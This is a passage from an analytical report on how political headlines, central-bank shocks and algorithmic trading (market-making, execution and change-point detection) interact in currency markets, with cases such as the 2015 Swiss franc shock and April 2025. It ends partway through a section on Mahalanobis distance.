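The euro fell back when the ECB announced the cut, then rose to $1.0740 before the press conference had begun. Investors had hoped for a larger cut and more stimulus, and the euro later passed $1.08. A program that bought euros on the false report and held them would have made money, while one that read the true announcement correctly and sold euros, on the rule that a rate cut weakens a currency, would soon have lost money. A backtest using only that day's prices would therefore have scored the false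 story as a useful signal.

Some rumours are easy to check. In September 2017 a rumour spread that a South Korean soldier had been shot on the border with North Korea, the kind of news that can move the yen. investingLive's *There are no legitimate news agencies reporting this* (2017) warned yen traders that the rumour appeared to be false.

### Old news that looks new

On Monday 4 March 2024 the yen rose after the Japanese newspaper Mainichi published a story. In *Mainichi with the headline* (2024), investingLive warned readers that Kyodo, a news agency, had carried the story before the weekend, so it was only reaching more people.

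The mistake matters because many systems let the influence of news fade with time. Kodeih and colleagues use a signal of this form:

signal now = original signal × e^(−λ × hours since publication)

where λ sets how fast it fades. If the signal halves every six hours, a story from Friday evening has lost 99.9% of its strength 60 hours later, on Monday morning. If the program then mistakes a second version for fresh news, the signal returns to full strength and the program trades on the same information twice.

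Removing duplicate headlines is hard because political stories develop through reports that resemble one another. In July 2025 one outlet reported that Trump had told Republican lawmakers he would fire Powell. Bloomberg then quoted an official who said it would happen soon, and others reported a draft dismissal letter. Commerzbank's analyst, in FXStreet's *USD* (2025), describes this sequence as an escalation that drove the euro above $1.17. A system that discarded similar headlines would have missed the later reports, but keeping them all would have meant counting much of the story three times.

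### Statements that are ambiguous or quickly reversed

The Powell scare lasted about an hour. By noon in Washington, Trump had told reporters that a dismissal was "highly unlikely", though he added, "I don't rule out anything", according to the Washington Examiner's *Don't do it, Don!* (2025).

MNI's *FOREX*, a market report from that day, gives the euro's range as $1.1563 to $1.1721, or 1.4%, and the dollar index's largest fall as 1.15%. *Trump's FX impact*, a commentary from the trade publication Risk.net, describes a 1.5% jump in the euro in 30 minutes, slightly more than MNI's range for the whole day. After the denial the euro traded at $1.1633, according to Kitco (2025), having given back a little over half of the day's range. MUFG's *Firing Powell risk is likely to persist* reports that the dollar had recovered all its losses by the next day.

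A program that bought euros at $1.17 and sold at $1.1633 lost nearly 0.6%, before spreads, even if it had read the first headline perfectly. The denial was harder to interpret, since Trump had made a dismissal less likely without ruling it out. A bet on a full reversal would have looked wrong that afternoon but right the next morning.

*Trump's FX impact* reports that trading volumes at some dealers rose sixfold in that half hour, and that traders had begun reacting to market activity instead of headlines because they knew Trump does not always follow through. Neither observation shows how many of the orders came from systems that trade on headlines.

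At about 7 am in New York on 23 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Trump posted that the two countries had held "very good and productive conversations". The S&P 500 rose 2.6% within minutes, according to Quartz. DIY Investor's *Markets whipsaw as Trump offers conflicting narratives* (2026) reports that the dollar also weakened, but gives no figure. About half an hour later Iran denied that any talks had taken place, and shares lost roughly half of their gain. Trump insisted that the talks were real, Fortune (2026) reports. It never became clear who was right, so a system could have verified that both statements were authentic without being able to determine which was true. Quartz says automated trading probably amplified the swings, but it does not measure the effect.

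Investors learned to bet that Trump would back down from threats. A program trained on past headlines can learn to make the same bet, but it will then be slow to react when he carries out a threat.

### Reading the news correctly and predicting the wrong effect

A system can also understand a statement perfectly and still misjudge its effect on the currency. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) finds that political pressure on the Fed to cut interest rates weakens the dollar, but the evidence is much stronger when the study leaves out the Trump presidencies. The paper suggests this is because pressure under other presidents came less often in clusters, so investors learned more from each instance. *Political pressure and markets reaction*, a closely related paper that uses language models to find such pressure, also links presidents' comments to a weaker dollar.

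A program trained on data from earlier presidencies could therefore overestimate the effect of another complaint about interest rates. Ignoring all news of political pressure on the Fed would also be a mistake, because some of it does move the dollar. The dollar moved by more than 1% on the reports of Powell's dismissal, and in January 2026 it fell against all major currencies after Powell said the Justice Department had served subpoenas on the Fed, according to ING.

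The same kind of news can also move a currency in the opposite direction. In late April 2025, good news on trade lifted the dollar. On 11 June 2026, Trump announced that he was cancelling planned strikes on Iran and that a peace agreement could follow within days. This was good news for the world economy, and Babypips (2026) reports that shares surged and oil fell in the early New York afternoon. But the dollar index fell 0.41% and the euro rose 0.42% to $1.1582, according to Euronext. Investors were taking more risk and had less use for dollars.

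The ECB had raised interest rates that day, which may account for part of the euro's gain. But the euro had been falling before Trump spoke, so its rise afterwards was probably larger than its gain for the day. A program that had learned in April 2025 to buy dollars whenever Trump said something reassuring would have lost money, even though it would have correctly labelled the headline "good news".

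### The night of the Brexit referendum

On the night of 23 June 2016, after Britain had voted on whether to leave the European Union, 382 areas announced their results as plain numbers, one by one over several hours. Sterling fell immediately after Sunderland's vote to leave, according to *Cyber-Risks in Paper Voting* (2019). Traders noticed the result quickly but took much longer to work out what it suggested about the areas still counting.

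*The behaviour of betting and currency markets* (Auld and Linton, 2017) calculated how fast they could have done so. The study started with the forecasts for each area that the political scientist Chris Hanretty had published on 7 June, and shifted them to match a polling-day survey that put Leave at 48.4%. As each result arrived, a statistical model compared it with the forecast for that area and updated the forecasts for the remaining areas.

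The speed of the update depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between the errors in different areas. If polls have misjudged the whole country, a surprise in one area makes similar surprises elsewhere more likely. In a simplified version, where every area is equally uncertain, m results that beat their forecasts by an average of s should raise the forecast for the other areas by

s × mρ ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

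By 1:17 am ten areas had reported, and Leave had beaten the forecasts by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Past general elections suggest a ρ of about 0.29. With that value, the formula raises Leave's expected share elsewhere by 2.6 points, from 48.4% to 51%, enough to win. If ρ is 0.01, the rise is only 0.3 points and Remain still looks likely to win. In a later summary, Auld finds that markets behaved as if ρ were between zero and 0.01.

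The full model gave Leave a 95% chance of winning at 1:43 am, after 15 results, and 99% at 2:03 am. The BBC projected the result at 4:39 am. Sterling fell by about 10% in all, but its price didn't reflect the outcome until well after 4 am. When the market settled in the morning, the pound was still more than 8% lower than the day before. The 2017 paper reported that betting prices adjusted more than an hour before sterling, but Auld and Linton later published a correction, and according to Auld's summary, both markets were about three hours behind the model.

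Auld and Linton already knew who had won when they built their model. But its main inputs were public within minutes of polls closing at 10 pm, before results began to arrive, and even a much lower ρ of 0.18 delayed the 95% forecast only until 2:05 am. A system that needed past examples would have had almost none, because Britain had held only two other national referendums, in 1975 and 2011. The study shows that no group of traders, human or automated, moved enough money to close the gap. But it uses prices and does not identify who was trading, so it cannot show whether headline-trading systems were slow, absent or switched off.

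### What language models change

Large language models (LLMs) can interpret wording that earlier software had no rule for. *Not All News Is Equal* (2026), a study of aluminium prices, cites several comparisons in which LLMs with extra training on financial text beat FinBERT, an older language model for financial news. Much of the research concerns shares. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) describes systems that turn a positive or negative label directly into a decision to buy a share or bet against it. It also cites a proposal to label news by its likely effect on the price instead of its tone. This approach would suit currencies, because good news can lower the dollar.

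LLMs are harder to test on past news, however, because their training data may include what happened next, a problem researchers call look-ahead bias. Powell was still chair in January 2026, and an LLM trained on that fact might label the July 2025 headline unimportant. A backtest would then show it avoiding the reversal, but in live trading it would not have had that information.

Two studies of company data measure the problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) examines forecasts of share returns and company investment. Its measure of the bias falls sharply for events after the model's training data end, which is strong evidence that the model's memory of those data had improved the earlier forecasts. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a series of models from scratch, each on text up to a given year, and finds that look-ahead bias inflates predictions of share returns. ChronoGPT,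 a third-party family of models, did not show the effect, but it predicted poorly.

Each remedy has a drawback. Hiding company names removes some clues, but a model may recognise an event from other details. Hiding names would do little to disguise a headline about firing the head of the Fed. Testing only on events after the training data end removes the bias but leaves a short test period. Training a separate model for each year is expensive.

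The evidence on currencies is more encouraging but covers slower kinds of trading. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, gave GPT-4o nearly 175,000 economic releases from 1996 to 2024, without dates, and asked whether each would strengthen or weaken the currency. A strategy that bought the two currencies with the best balance of answers and sold the two with the worst had a Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by volatility) above 0.7. When Izadyar asked the model to guess the year of each release, it was right only 5.6% of the time, compared with about 3.4% for random guesses among 29 years. Three other tests also found no sign that memory explained the profits.

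Even so, GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, so only the last year of the test was certain to fall outside them. The inputs were numbers with consensus forecasts, and the strategy worked best when it combined three to five years of releases, so the test was unlike trading on a surprise political headline.

Kodeih and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label 927 articles from June 2024 to June 2026, all published after the model's training data ended. The timing of news improved forecasts more than any other single input, and the model's labels for what the news meant added some information as a group. The study measures forecasting accuracy, not trading profits. Its sample includes 16 July 2025, but its hourly prices are too coarse to trace the euro's jump that day, which took about half an hour.

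## What market-making and execution algorithms do in a shock

When political news causes errors in a forecasting model or a headline-trading system, its owner bears most of the loss. But market-making and execution algorithms can make trading worse for everyone, because other traders rely on market-makers' quotes, and a large order executed regardless of price can move the market a long way.

### How a market-making algorithm sets its prices

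Firms keep their pricing formulas secret, but much of the published work builds on the model in Avellaneda and Stoikov's *High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (2008). *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks the model among the field's most important contributions. The model describes stock trading, but its logic also applies to currencies.

The algorithm starts from the mid-price and adjusts it for what its owner already holds:

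inventory-adjusted price = s − qγσ²(T − t)

It then sets its buying price below this level and its selling price the same distance above it. The gap between the two is

total spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Mid-price | 100 |
| q | Units the owner holds (negative if the owner has sold more than it had) | 1 |
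| γ | Risk aversion: how strongly the owner dislikes uncertain profits | 0.1 |
| σ | Volatility of the mid-price | 2 |
| T − t | Time left until the end of the trading period | 1 |
| k | How quickly incoming orders dry up as the algorithm's prices move away from the mid-price | 1.5 |

The adjustment to the mid-price comes from the risk of holding inventory. If the owner keeps q units until time T, the variance of their value is q²σ²(T − t). In the model, the owner would give up ½γq²σ²(T − t) to remove that risk. Because q is squared, each extra unit adds more risk than the one before, so the owner will pay less for it, and the algorithm lowers both of its prices as the holding grows.

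The spread has two parts. One pays the owner for risk and grows with volatility. The other depends on k, which describes how quickly orders fall as prices get worse for customers. When k is high, the algorithm has to keep its spread narrow.

Both risk terms are proportional to σ², so tripling volatility multiplies each by nine. The example uses the values from Avellaneda and Stoikov's simulations, except that the owner already holds one unit.

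| | σ = 2 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Downward shift for one unit held | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| Risk part of the spread | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| Order-flow part of the spread | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Total spread | 1.69 | 4.89 |
| Buying price | 98.75 | 93.95 |
| Selling price | 100.45 | 98.85 |

The total spread only about triples, because the order-flow part stays the same. The change in the selling price matters more, because at the higher volatility the algorithm offers to sell at 98.85, below the mid-price of 100. If other traders are still bidding close to 100, that offer trades at once, and a program that normally supplies liquidity is now taking it, even though the software is working correctly. The formulas are approximations that work best for small holdings, so the exact prices matter less than the direction of the change.

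The inventory adjustment reduces risk but slightly lowers average profit. In 1,000 simulated runs, Avellaneda and Stoikov compared it with a strategy that quoted the same average spread but always centred it on the mid-price. The inventory strategy's average profit was 65.0, against 68.4 for the centred strategy, and the standard deviation of its profit was 6.6, against 12.7.

Those simulations kept σ and k constant, which is unrealistic in a political shock. When the order book thins out, each incoming order moves the price further and k falls. If k dropped from 1.5 to 0.5, the order-flow part of the spread would rise from 1.29 to 3.65, even with no change in volatility. The model also leaves out the risk of trading with better-informed traders. Just after a headline, the first traders to accept an algorithm's old price are likely to be those who have already read the news. *Dealing with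 the Inventory Risk. A solution to the market making problem* (2011) describes later models that allow for better-informed traders, price impact and partly predictable price moves.

### Rules that stop an algorithm quoting

The formulas produce a price in any conditions, so firms add rules that override them. A loss limit switches the program off once it has lost a set amount. An inventory cap stops it from buying more when it already holds too much. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025), a guide to market-making on bets about future events, combines such a cap with a filter that widens or withdraws quotes when orders suddenly pile up on one side.

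Other rules check the data. For example, a program might refuse to quote when its latest outside price is more than half a second old, or when two venues disagree by more than ten pips. Without such a check, it might keep offering euros at a price that is now too low, and faster traders would buy them. Even with a good check, a program may be unable to cancel its orders in time. In January 2015, EBS did not let traders cancel an order in the main currency pairs until it had been displayed for 250 milliseconds.

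A program may also lose a data feed. The BIS report on execution algorithms found that most take their reference prices from the main trading platforms, and that some may stop working if those prices are cut off. A market-making algorithm that uses prices from one market to set its prices in another has the same weakness.

Firms also build in "kill switches", which halt a program automatically. The BIS lists malfunction, lack of liquidity, unexplained volatility and unusual trading activity as triggers for execution algorithms. A political shock produces the last three, so a rule meant to catch faulty software can also stop software that is working properly. The spot currency market has no market-wide halt, so each firm's program stops at its own threshold while the others keep trading with fewer prices available.

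### Why some algorithms trade at any price

Many execution algorithms prioritize completing an order over the price they get. The BIS found that the most widely used type was also the simplest. It buys or sells in equal pieces at regular intervals, though it may vary the timing a little. Unless the user has set a price limit, it keeps selling euros for francs at the same pace whether the euro is at 1.20 francs or 0.90.

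A percentage-of-volume algorithm can be worse in a shock, because it trades a fixed share of whatever the market trades. If total volume rises eightfold, so does its rate of trading. A "sweeping" algorithm takes every available offer up to its limit price, so a loose limit in a thin market can lead to trades at very bad prices. Pegged algorithms instead wait at the best price for somebody to trade with them, and may leave much of the order unfilled as the market moves away.

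Banks and brokers also run programs to reduce risks they already have. A broker's liquidation program closes a client's position at whatever price it can get, because any loss beyond the client's deposit may fall on the broker. A bank hedging options it has sold is under similar pressure to trade quickly, since waiting for a better price would be betting its own money on a reversal.

*The Last Look…*, an opinion column in the trade publication The Full FX, describes firms that have promoted indifference to price as a service, in effect offering to finish the order without worrying about market impact.

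Execution algorithms did better in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic more than quadrupled volatility in most currencies, to a level the BIS describes as high but not extreme. The BIS reports that algorithm volumes more than doubled at most providers, partly because dealers were charging much more to take on large trades themselves. Clients who used patient algorithms generally got better prices than those who traded immediately with a dealer. But some of the more adaptive algorithms had to be retuned by hand because they could not adjust quickly enough to the sudden change at the end of February.

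### The Swiss franc on 15 January 2015

A far more extreme test had come five years earlier. From September 2011 the Swiss National Bank (SNB) kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs by promising to buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency. Its governor repeated the promise on 18 December 2014. Four weeks later, the SNB abandoned the policy without warning.

Breedon and colleagues studied EBS records of trades made between 8:00 and 17:00 GMT from 5 to 23 January 2015. The records time each trade to the millisecond and distinguish between people, banks' computers and non-bank firms' computers. They also show who supplied liquidity by posting an order and waiting, and who consumed it by trading against that order immediately.

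Before the announcement, bids in the order book totaled more than €450 million when the snapshots taken within each second are added together. The researchers presume that most of these bids came from the SNB. The large bids disappeared at 9:29:45, and the announcement followed at 9:30:00. For 44 seconds the exchange rate hardly moved, although the buyer that had supported it for more than three years was gone. A headline-trading system that interpreted the press release correctly would have had time to buy francs at almost the old price, but evidently nobody bought enough to move the rate.

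At 9:30:44 the euro fell through 1.20 francs. Buy and sell orders became scarce, and several times during 9:31 nobody bid for euros for a few seconds. Hedgeweek's *Absorbing currency market liquidity shocks* reports that the euro reached 0.85 francs within twenty minutes, then recovered to almost one franc. A fall from 1.20 to 0.85 is a 29% loss for the euro but a 41% gain for the franc, which helps explain why published figures for the move differ so much.

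Just after 9:53, bids worth about €4 billion appeared by the same measure, again presumably from the SNB. Their prices changed so often that few led to trades, but everyone could see them. They remained until 10:52, and smaller groups of bids came and went afterwards.

The 23 minutes between the announcement and the return of the large bids show most clearly how traders behaved without the SNB. The non-bank shares below are the remainder after subtracting the published figures for people and banks.

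| Trader | Share of liquidity supplied | Share of liquidity consumed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 21% |
| Banks' algorithms | 40% | 55% |
| Non-bank firms' algorithms | About 9% | About 24% |

Breedon and colleagues attribute more than 79% of the franc's rise in this period to the banks' algorithms, which mostly carried out orders for clients or hedged the banks' own risks. Several times between 9:31 and 9:36, these algorithms traded at prices far from those of the preceding trades. Human traders took the other side of many of these trades.

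To see who contributed most to volatility, the researchers squared the price change at each trade and credited it to the trader who had consumed liquidity. On this measure, banks' algorithms accounted for 90.7% of the day's price variance in the euro–franc rate, up from 45% in the days before. Squaring gives large price changes more weight, so one 10% jump counts as much as a hundred 1% moves. But a second measure, designed to reduce the effect of jumps, gave almost the same share, 91%.

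Volatility can be useful if it moves the price towards its new value. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate how much each group's trades contributed to lasting price changes. On the day of the announcement, people accounted for 69% of those changes and banks' algorithms for 18%. The contribution of non-bank algorithms fell from about 32% in the days before to less than 1% that day.

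Algorithms also offered worse prices than people did. Before the announcement, the median gap between the mid-price and the trade price was 0.21 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for each group. On the day, it rose to 0.92 when a person supplied the liquidity, 1.22 when a bank's algorithm did and 1.91 when a non-bank algorithm did. These figures cover the whole trading day, so they understate how bad conditions were in the first few minutes.

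In a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Breedon, Chen and colleagues add that the prices of different currency pairs became inconsistent with one another. Sometimes a trader could change euros into francs, francs into dollars and dollars back into euros at a profit. Such opportunities became 100 times more frequent and 20 times larger on average. Algorithms had traded on these gaps in the days before the shock, but in the week after it no group responded to them reliably. Currency pairs that did not involve the franc were largely unaffected.

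Option hedging is one likely reason banks' algorithms bought so many francs. Banks had sold companies and other clients protection against a stronger franc. Using a separate database of option contracts, Breedon and colleagues found that the ten largest dealers had a net position of €84 billion in face value. They calculated that each 1% move in the exchange rate could have required about €4.5 billion of hedging. That estimate applies only to small moves near the starting rate, so it can't be multiplied by 29 to estimate the hedging for a 29% move. The EBS data do not show which desk sent each order, and in their blog post the researchers describe the link to option hedging as speculation.

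### How far the franc evidence goes

EBS estimated that about 30% of the "banks' algorithms" category consisted of simple systems that collect customers' orders and pass them on. A trade that a client placed by hand on a bank's website could therefore appear in the data as algorithmic. The category also includes liquidation programs, option hedging and some proprietary trading by banks. The study shows that the most damaging orders arrived through banks' computers, but not that software made every decision behind them.

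The measures of blame have a similar weakness. They attribute each price change to the trader who consumed liquidity, but an ordinary order can cause a large move when nobody has posted a price nearby. Some of the 79% and the 90.7% may therefore be due to other traders withdrawing their quotes.

Because the data are anonymous, Breedon and colleagues had to infer which trades were the SNB's. They attributed a trade to the SNB if bids totalled at least €20 million, a person had posted the order and the price ended in 00 or 50, as the SNB's prices often had in the past. The SNB may also have traded by telephone, which the data do not include. The SNB would count as a human trader supplying liquidity, so its trades might explain the contrast between people and algorithms. But people still supplied more liquidity than they consumed when the researchers removed the suspected SNB trades, and also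 in the first 23 minutes, when the SNB is thought to have stayed out of the market. The SNB alone is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast.

Breedon, Chen and colleagues have become more cautious in their wording. *Judgement Day* (2018) said that algorithmic trading "contributed to" the deterioration of the market, and the abstract of the 2019 version added that banks' agency algorithms had been particularly harmful. The 2023 journal version says that algorithmic trading, "broadly defined, appears to have contributed", and its abstract no longer singles out agency algorithms. The new abstract also gives more credit to the SNB, which it says helped mainly by signalling and not by trading. Human traders could interpret those signals more easily than algorithms, which may explain why they steadied the market. If so, their advantage depended partly on the central bank's signals, and they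 might do less well in a political shock without them.

### April 2025

The tariff shock that reversed the dollar's usual relationship with share prices was a much milder test of liquidity. BIS's *Non-visible trading and FX liquidity conditions in April 2025* (2025) found no clear signs that the market had stopped working properly. Spreads were resilient despite the volatility, and trades moved prices notably less than in March 2020.

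The article gives much of the credit to internal matching, in which a dealer offsets one client's trade against another's. Suppose a client sells a dealer €50 million, and a minute later another client buys €45 million. The dealer then needs to sell only €5 million elsewhere. In the pricing formula, q falls from 50 to 5 and the inventory adjustment shrinks by 90%, so a rise in volatility changes the dealer's prices less. Other dealers see little of the trade, so they have less reason to change their prices.

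Dealers in the major trading centres matched more than 80% of client trades in this way, so they used the main platforms only modestly more than usual. Small changes in this share have a large effect on how much dealers must hedge elsewhere. If clients trade $100 billion, matching 80% leaves dealers with $20 billion to hedge, while matching 60% leaves them with $40 billion.

The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because dealers interpret internal matching in different ways, some much more broadly than others, as the BIS noted in 2020. Its 2019 survey counted a trade as hedged externally only if the dealer used an anonymous platform, so a hedge arranged directly with another bank might have counted as internal.

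Dealers interviewed by the trade press described a more fragile market. FX Markets' *FX liquidity ‘worse than Covid’ amid tariff volatility, dealers say* reports that the amount available for a single trade fell to as little as $20 million before the US paused the tariffs on 9 April. According to one account in the article, a trader who took every offer in the euro–dollar order books could normally trade perhaps $70–80 million at once. A month later, FX Markets' *Disclosed trading an oasis in the FX liquidity ‘mirage’* reported wider spreads and extremely challenging conditions in April, though dealers also said that trading between parties who knew each other's identities had supported the market.

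Trading options also became harder. IFR's *FX options markets buckle under tariff strain* (2025) reports traders' estimates that new hedging by companies fell by roughly 40% after 2 April, which left other investors with fewer parties to trade with. A bank that cannot easily buy options to offset those it has sold may have to hedge more in the spot market, though the report offers little direct evidence about spot liquidity.

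*Automated market-making tested by intraday FX vol*, a Risk.net article, reports that some dealers suspected pricing algorithms of amplifying sudden moves after Trump's tariff announcements by reacting to volatility and limiting how much risk they took on. The Avellaneda–Stoikov formulas would predict this. But the article predates the 2 April announcement, so it concerns earlier tariff news, and it reports the dealers' opinion, not a measurement.

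The two accounts of April differ partly because they cover different periods. The BIS compared conditions over the whole month with those in the previous quarter, while the most alarming reports came from the days before the pause. If spreads had doubled on five of the month's 22 weekdays and stayed normal on the rest, the monthly average would have risen by only 23%.

Spreads and price impact can also look normal while the order book is thin. Because execution algorithms trade in small pieces, market-makers have less reason to display large amounts at once. A trader who needs to buy $80 million immediately may find only $20 million on offer, while an algorithm buying $1 million at a time gets a good price because new offers keep arriving. The BIS evidence is a better guide to conditions for most trades over the month, while the dealers' reports are more useful for very large trades in the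 worst week. Neither establishes whether liquidity for those large trades was worse than in March 2020.

### Why the franc market broke down and the dollar market did not

Size explains much of the difference. The franc rose by about 41% against the euro in twenty minutes, whereas the dollar fell by a little under 6% in three weeks. The cap had also kept the euro–franc rate almost still, so an algorithm that estimated σ from the preceding weeks would have used a very low figure. The formula would have produced a narrow spread and only a slight price adjustment, even for a large holding. If volatility rose a hundredfold, the risk terms would have risen ten-thousandfold. In 2025, months of tariff news had already given traders' algorithms recent examples of volatile days.

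The euro–franc market had also come to depend on one buyer, the SNB. When it withdrew, other traders had to find a new price with little idea of where it should be, and most of those in a hurry needed francs. Dealers can match client trades internally only if some clients want to buy while others want to sell. The high matching rates of April 2025 suggest that dealers still had both buyers and sellers, even as the dollar fell.

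After the franc shock, according to the Full FX column, a growing number of dealers stopped managing clients' orders at their own risk and passed them on instead, or added rules that made the service less attractive. This protects the dealers but leaves clients exposed until their orders are filled. Better algorithms and more internal matching may also have helped in 2025, but nobody can separate their effects from those of a smaller shock in a larger market.

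The data for the two episodes also differ. Breedon and colleagues had EBS data that identified the kind of trader on each side of every trade, while the BIS article on April 2025 reports only how the market as a whole performed. The article therefore cannot show whether market-making algorithms stayed active that month or whether people and internal matching made up for those that withdrew.

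## How a shift can be detected

The sooner a firm notices that the market has changed, the less its algorithms lose by trading on old patterns. A detector is a program that monitors a stream of data and raises an alarm when new observations no longer fit earlier ones. It looks for a change point, the moment when the process generating the data changes. *CHASM* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in how variables depend on one another, judges detectors partly by the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed and the average delay in detecting a real change.

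### Cumulative sums

The simplest detector raises an alarm whenever a single observation is more than three standard deviations from its average. It is slow to find small, lasting changes, because no one day looks strange. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which engineers use to monitor factory output, adds the small surprises together. Let z be an observation minus its normal average, divided by its normal standard deviation. Then

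S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k pulls the sum back towards zero in normal times. The sum cannot go below zero, so a long run of low values cannot hide a later rise. A second sum, using −z, catches falls. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best k is half the shift the user most wants to find. A smaller k reacts slowly to large shifts, and a larger one reacts slowly to small ones.

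In a CUSUM chart, the common choice of k = 0.5 targets a shift of one standard deviation. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the average number of observations before an alarm for a two-sided chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | CUSUM | Three-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
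| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

With daily data, the CUSUM takes about two weeks to detect a shift of one standard deviation and gives a false alarm a little more often than once every two years. The three-deviation rule detects large shifts faster, so engineers often run both.

If a detector gives one false alarm about every two years on average, a firm that uses it to monitor 30 unrelated series will get one about every 15 trading days. Even with one series, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 250-day year is about 42%. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), a review, describes stricter standards that limit the probability of any false alarm over a set period, or over the whole life of the detector.

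These figures hold when observations are independent and normally distributed, and the user knows their true average and standard deviation. Exchange-rate changes violate all three conditions. Volatile days come in clusters, and extreme days are far more common than a normal distribution implies. From a starting value of zero, a single move of more than 5.5 standard deviations sets off the alarm. That happens about once in 26 million days under a normal distribution, but about once in 680 days under a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common stand-in for market returns. Extreme days alone would then cause a false alarm every two or three years, on top of the usual ones.

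A one-day move of six standard deviations raises the sum from 0 to 5.5 and triggers the alarm at once. But if daily volatility was 0.4%, the exchange rate has already moved 2.4%, and a program with a position of 1.25 times its capital in the wrong direction has lost 3% of that capital.

A CUSUM can detect different kinds of shift depending on the series it monitors. Daily exchange-rate changes reveal a new trend, squared changes reveal higher volatility, and spreads reveal a loss of liquidity. To monitor a correlation, a firm can multiply each day's standardised share-price move by the standardised move in the dollar, since the average of this product is the correlation. If the correlation goes from −0.5 to +0.3, roughly as it did in 2025, the average rises by about 0.7 of the daily product's standard deviation. According to the table, detection would then take between 10 and 38 trading days.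 This estimate is rough because such products are far from normally distributed, but it suggests that much of a ten-week reversal could pass before a CUSUM raises an alarm.

### Bayesian change-point detection

A CUSUM gives no probability that the market has changed. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, provide one by tracking the run length, which is the time since the last change. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates it with each observation:

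1. For each run length r, predict the new observation using only the last r observations.
2. Multiply the probability of each r by the likelihood of the new observation under that prediction.
3. Let each run either continue, with probability 1 − H, or end, with probability H.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.

H is the hazard rate, the user's estimate of how often changes happen. If H = 1/250, the user is assuming about one change per trading year.

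In a simplified example, either the exchange rate still has its old daily volatility of 0.4%, or a new run has just begun with volatility of 1.2%. Before the day's trading, the probability of a new run is 1/250, or 0.4%. The rate then moves by 1.5%, which is about 173 times as likely under the new volatility, so the probability of a new run rises to 41%. A 1% move the next day raises it to 79%. If the first move had been 0.8%, which is two standard deviations under the old volatility, the probability would still have been below 1% after that move.

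A CUSUM starting from zero would also raise its alarm on the second day, but only if both moves were in the same direction. The moves are 3.75 and 2.5 old standard deviations, which would take the sum to 5.25. The Bayesian version responds only to the size of the moves, so it would also catch a market that fell sharply one day and rebounded the next.

Adams and MacKay applied the method to daily returns on the Dow Jones share index from July 1972 to June 1975, with a hazard rate of 1/250. They assumed that volatility stayed constant between changes. Their chart marks three political events: the conviction of two Watergate conspirators in January 1973, the start of the OPEC oil embargo that October, and President Nixon's resignation in August 1974. This was a demonstration on shares rather than currencies, and they reported neither the number of false alarms nor the delay in detecting changes.

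The method is useful for trading because it also produces a forecast. After a likely change, it gives less weight to old data, and its forecasts become less certain. But it treats the periods before and after a change as unrelated, so if the old pattern returns, the method has to learn it from scratch.

### Models with recurring regimes

A hidden Markov model does remember old regimes. It assumes that the market switches among a small number of regimes, each with its own average return and volatility. Nobody observes the regime directly, so the model infers it from prices. Each period, it first allows for a switch:

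P(stressed next) = P(stressed now) × P(stay stressed) + P(calm now) × P(become stressed)

It then raises or lowers this probability according to how well each regime explains the new return.

In *Long Swings in the Exchange Rate*, Engel and Hamilton (1989) fitted a separate two-regime model to the dollar's exchange rate against each of three currencies, using quarterly data from 1973 to early 1988.

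| | German mark | French franc | British pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quarterly change while the dollar falls | +4.0% | +3.3% | +2.6% |
| Average quarterly change while the dollar rises | −1.2% | −2.7% | −3.8% |
| Expected length of a falling-dollar regime, in quarters | 7 | 6 | 14 |
| Expected length of a rising-dollar regime, in quarters | 14 | 11 | 12 |

A regime's expected length in quarters is 1 ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of staying in it for another quarter. For the mark's rising-dollar regime, p was about 0.93, which gives about 14 quarters. The researchers also tried fitting a single shared regime to all three currencies, but it fit none of them well, probably because events in each country mattered too.

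The model forecasts less well than it fits past data. Engel and Hamilton re-estimated it on data up to the end of 1983 and forecast the following four years, which included the dollar's turn in 1985. The model generally beat a random walk with a trend, mostly at short horizons, but a forecast of no change significantly beat both. Engel (1994), in *Can the Markov switching model forecast exchange rates?*, extended the work to 18 exchange rates. The model fitted many of them well, but the squared errors of its forecasts were no smaller than a random walk's. There was some evidence that it predicted the direction of change better.

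Charts of past regimes can make these models look quicker to detect a shift than they are. *ASRI* (2026), a study of risk in cryptocurrency markets, explains the difference between filtering, which estimates today's regime from data up to today, and smoothing, which uses the whole sample, including later data. Engel and Hamilton's charts show smoothed probabilities, which are reasonable for describing history, but a trader in early 1985 had only the filtered probabilities.

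In simulations, *Multi-regime Markov-switching models with time-varying transition probabilities* (2026) finds very small errors in filtered probabilities when the model has the right form. However, it measures these errors against the probabilities that the same filter would give if it used the true parameters, so a filter could have almost no error and still be slow to detect a switch.

A hidden Markov model can quickly detect the return of a regime that appeared in its training data. If a political shock creates a new regime, the model must assign the new data to whichever old regime fits best, even if the fit is poor. A model with only two regimes, calm and stressed, would probably have classified April 2025 as stressed and continued to predict that the dollar would rise when shares fell, as it had in most earlier periods of stress.

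### Measuring how unusual the data are

Distance tests compare new data with old data and need no list of regimes. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a set of simultaneous moves is, given the usual volatilities and correlations:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

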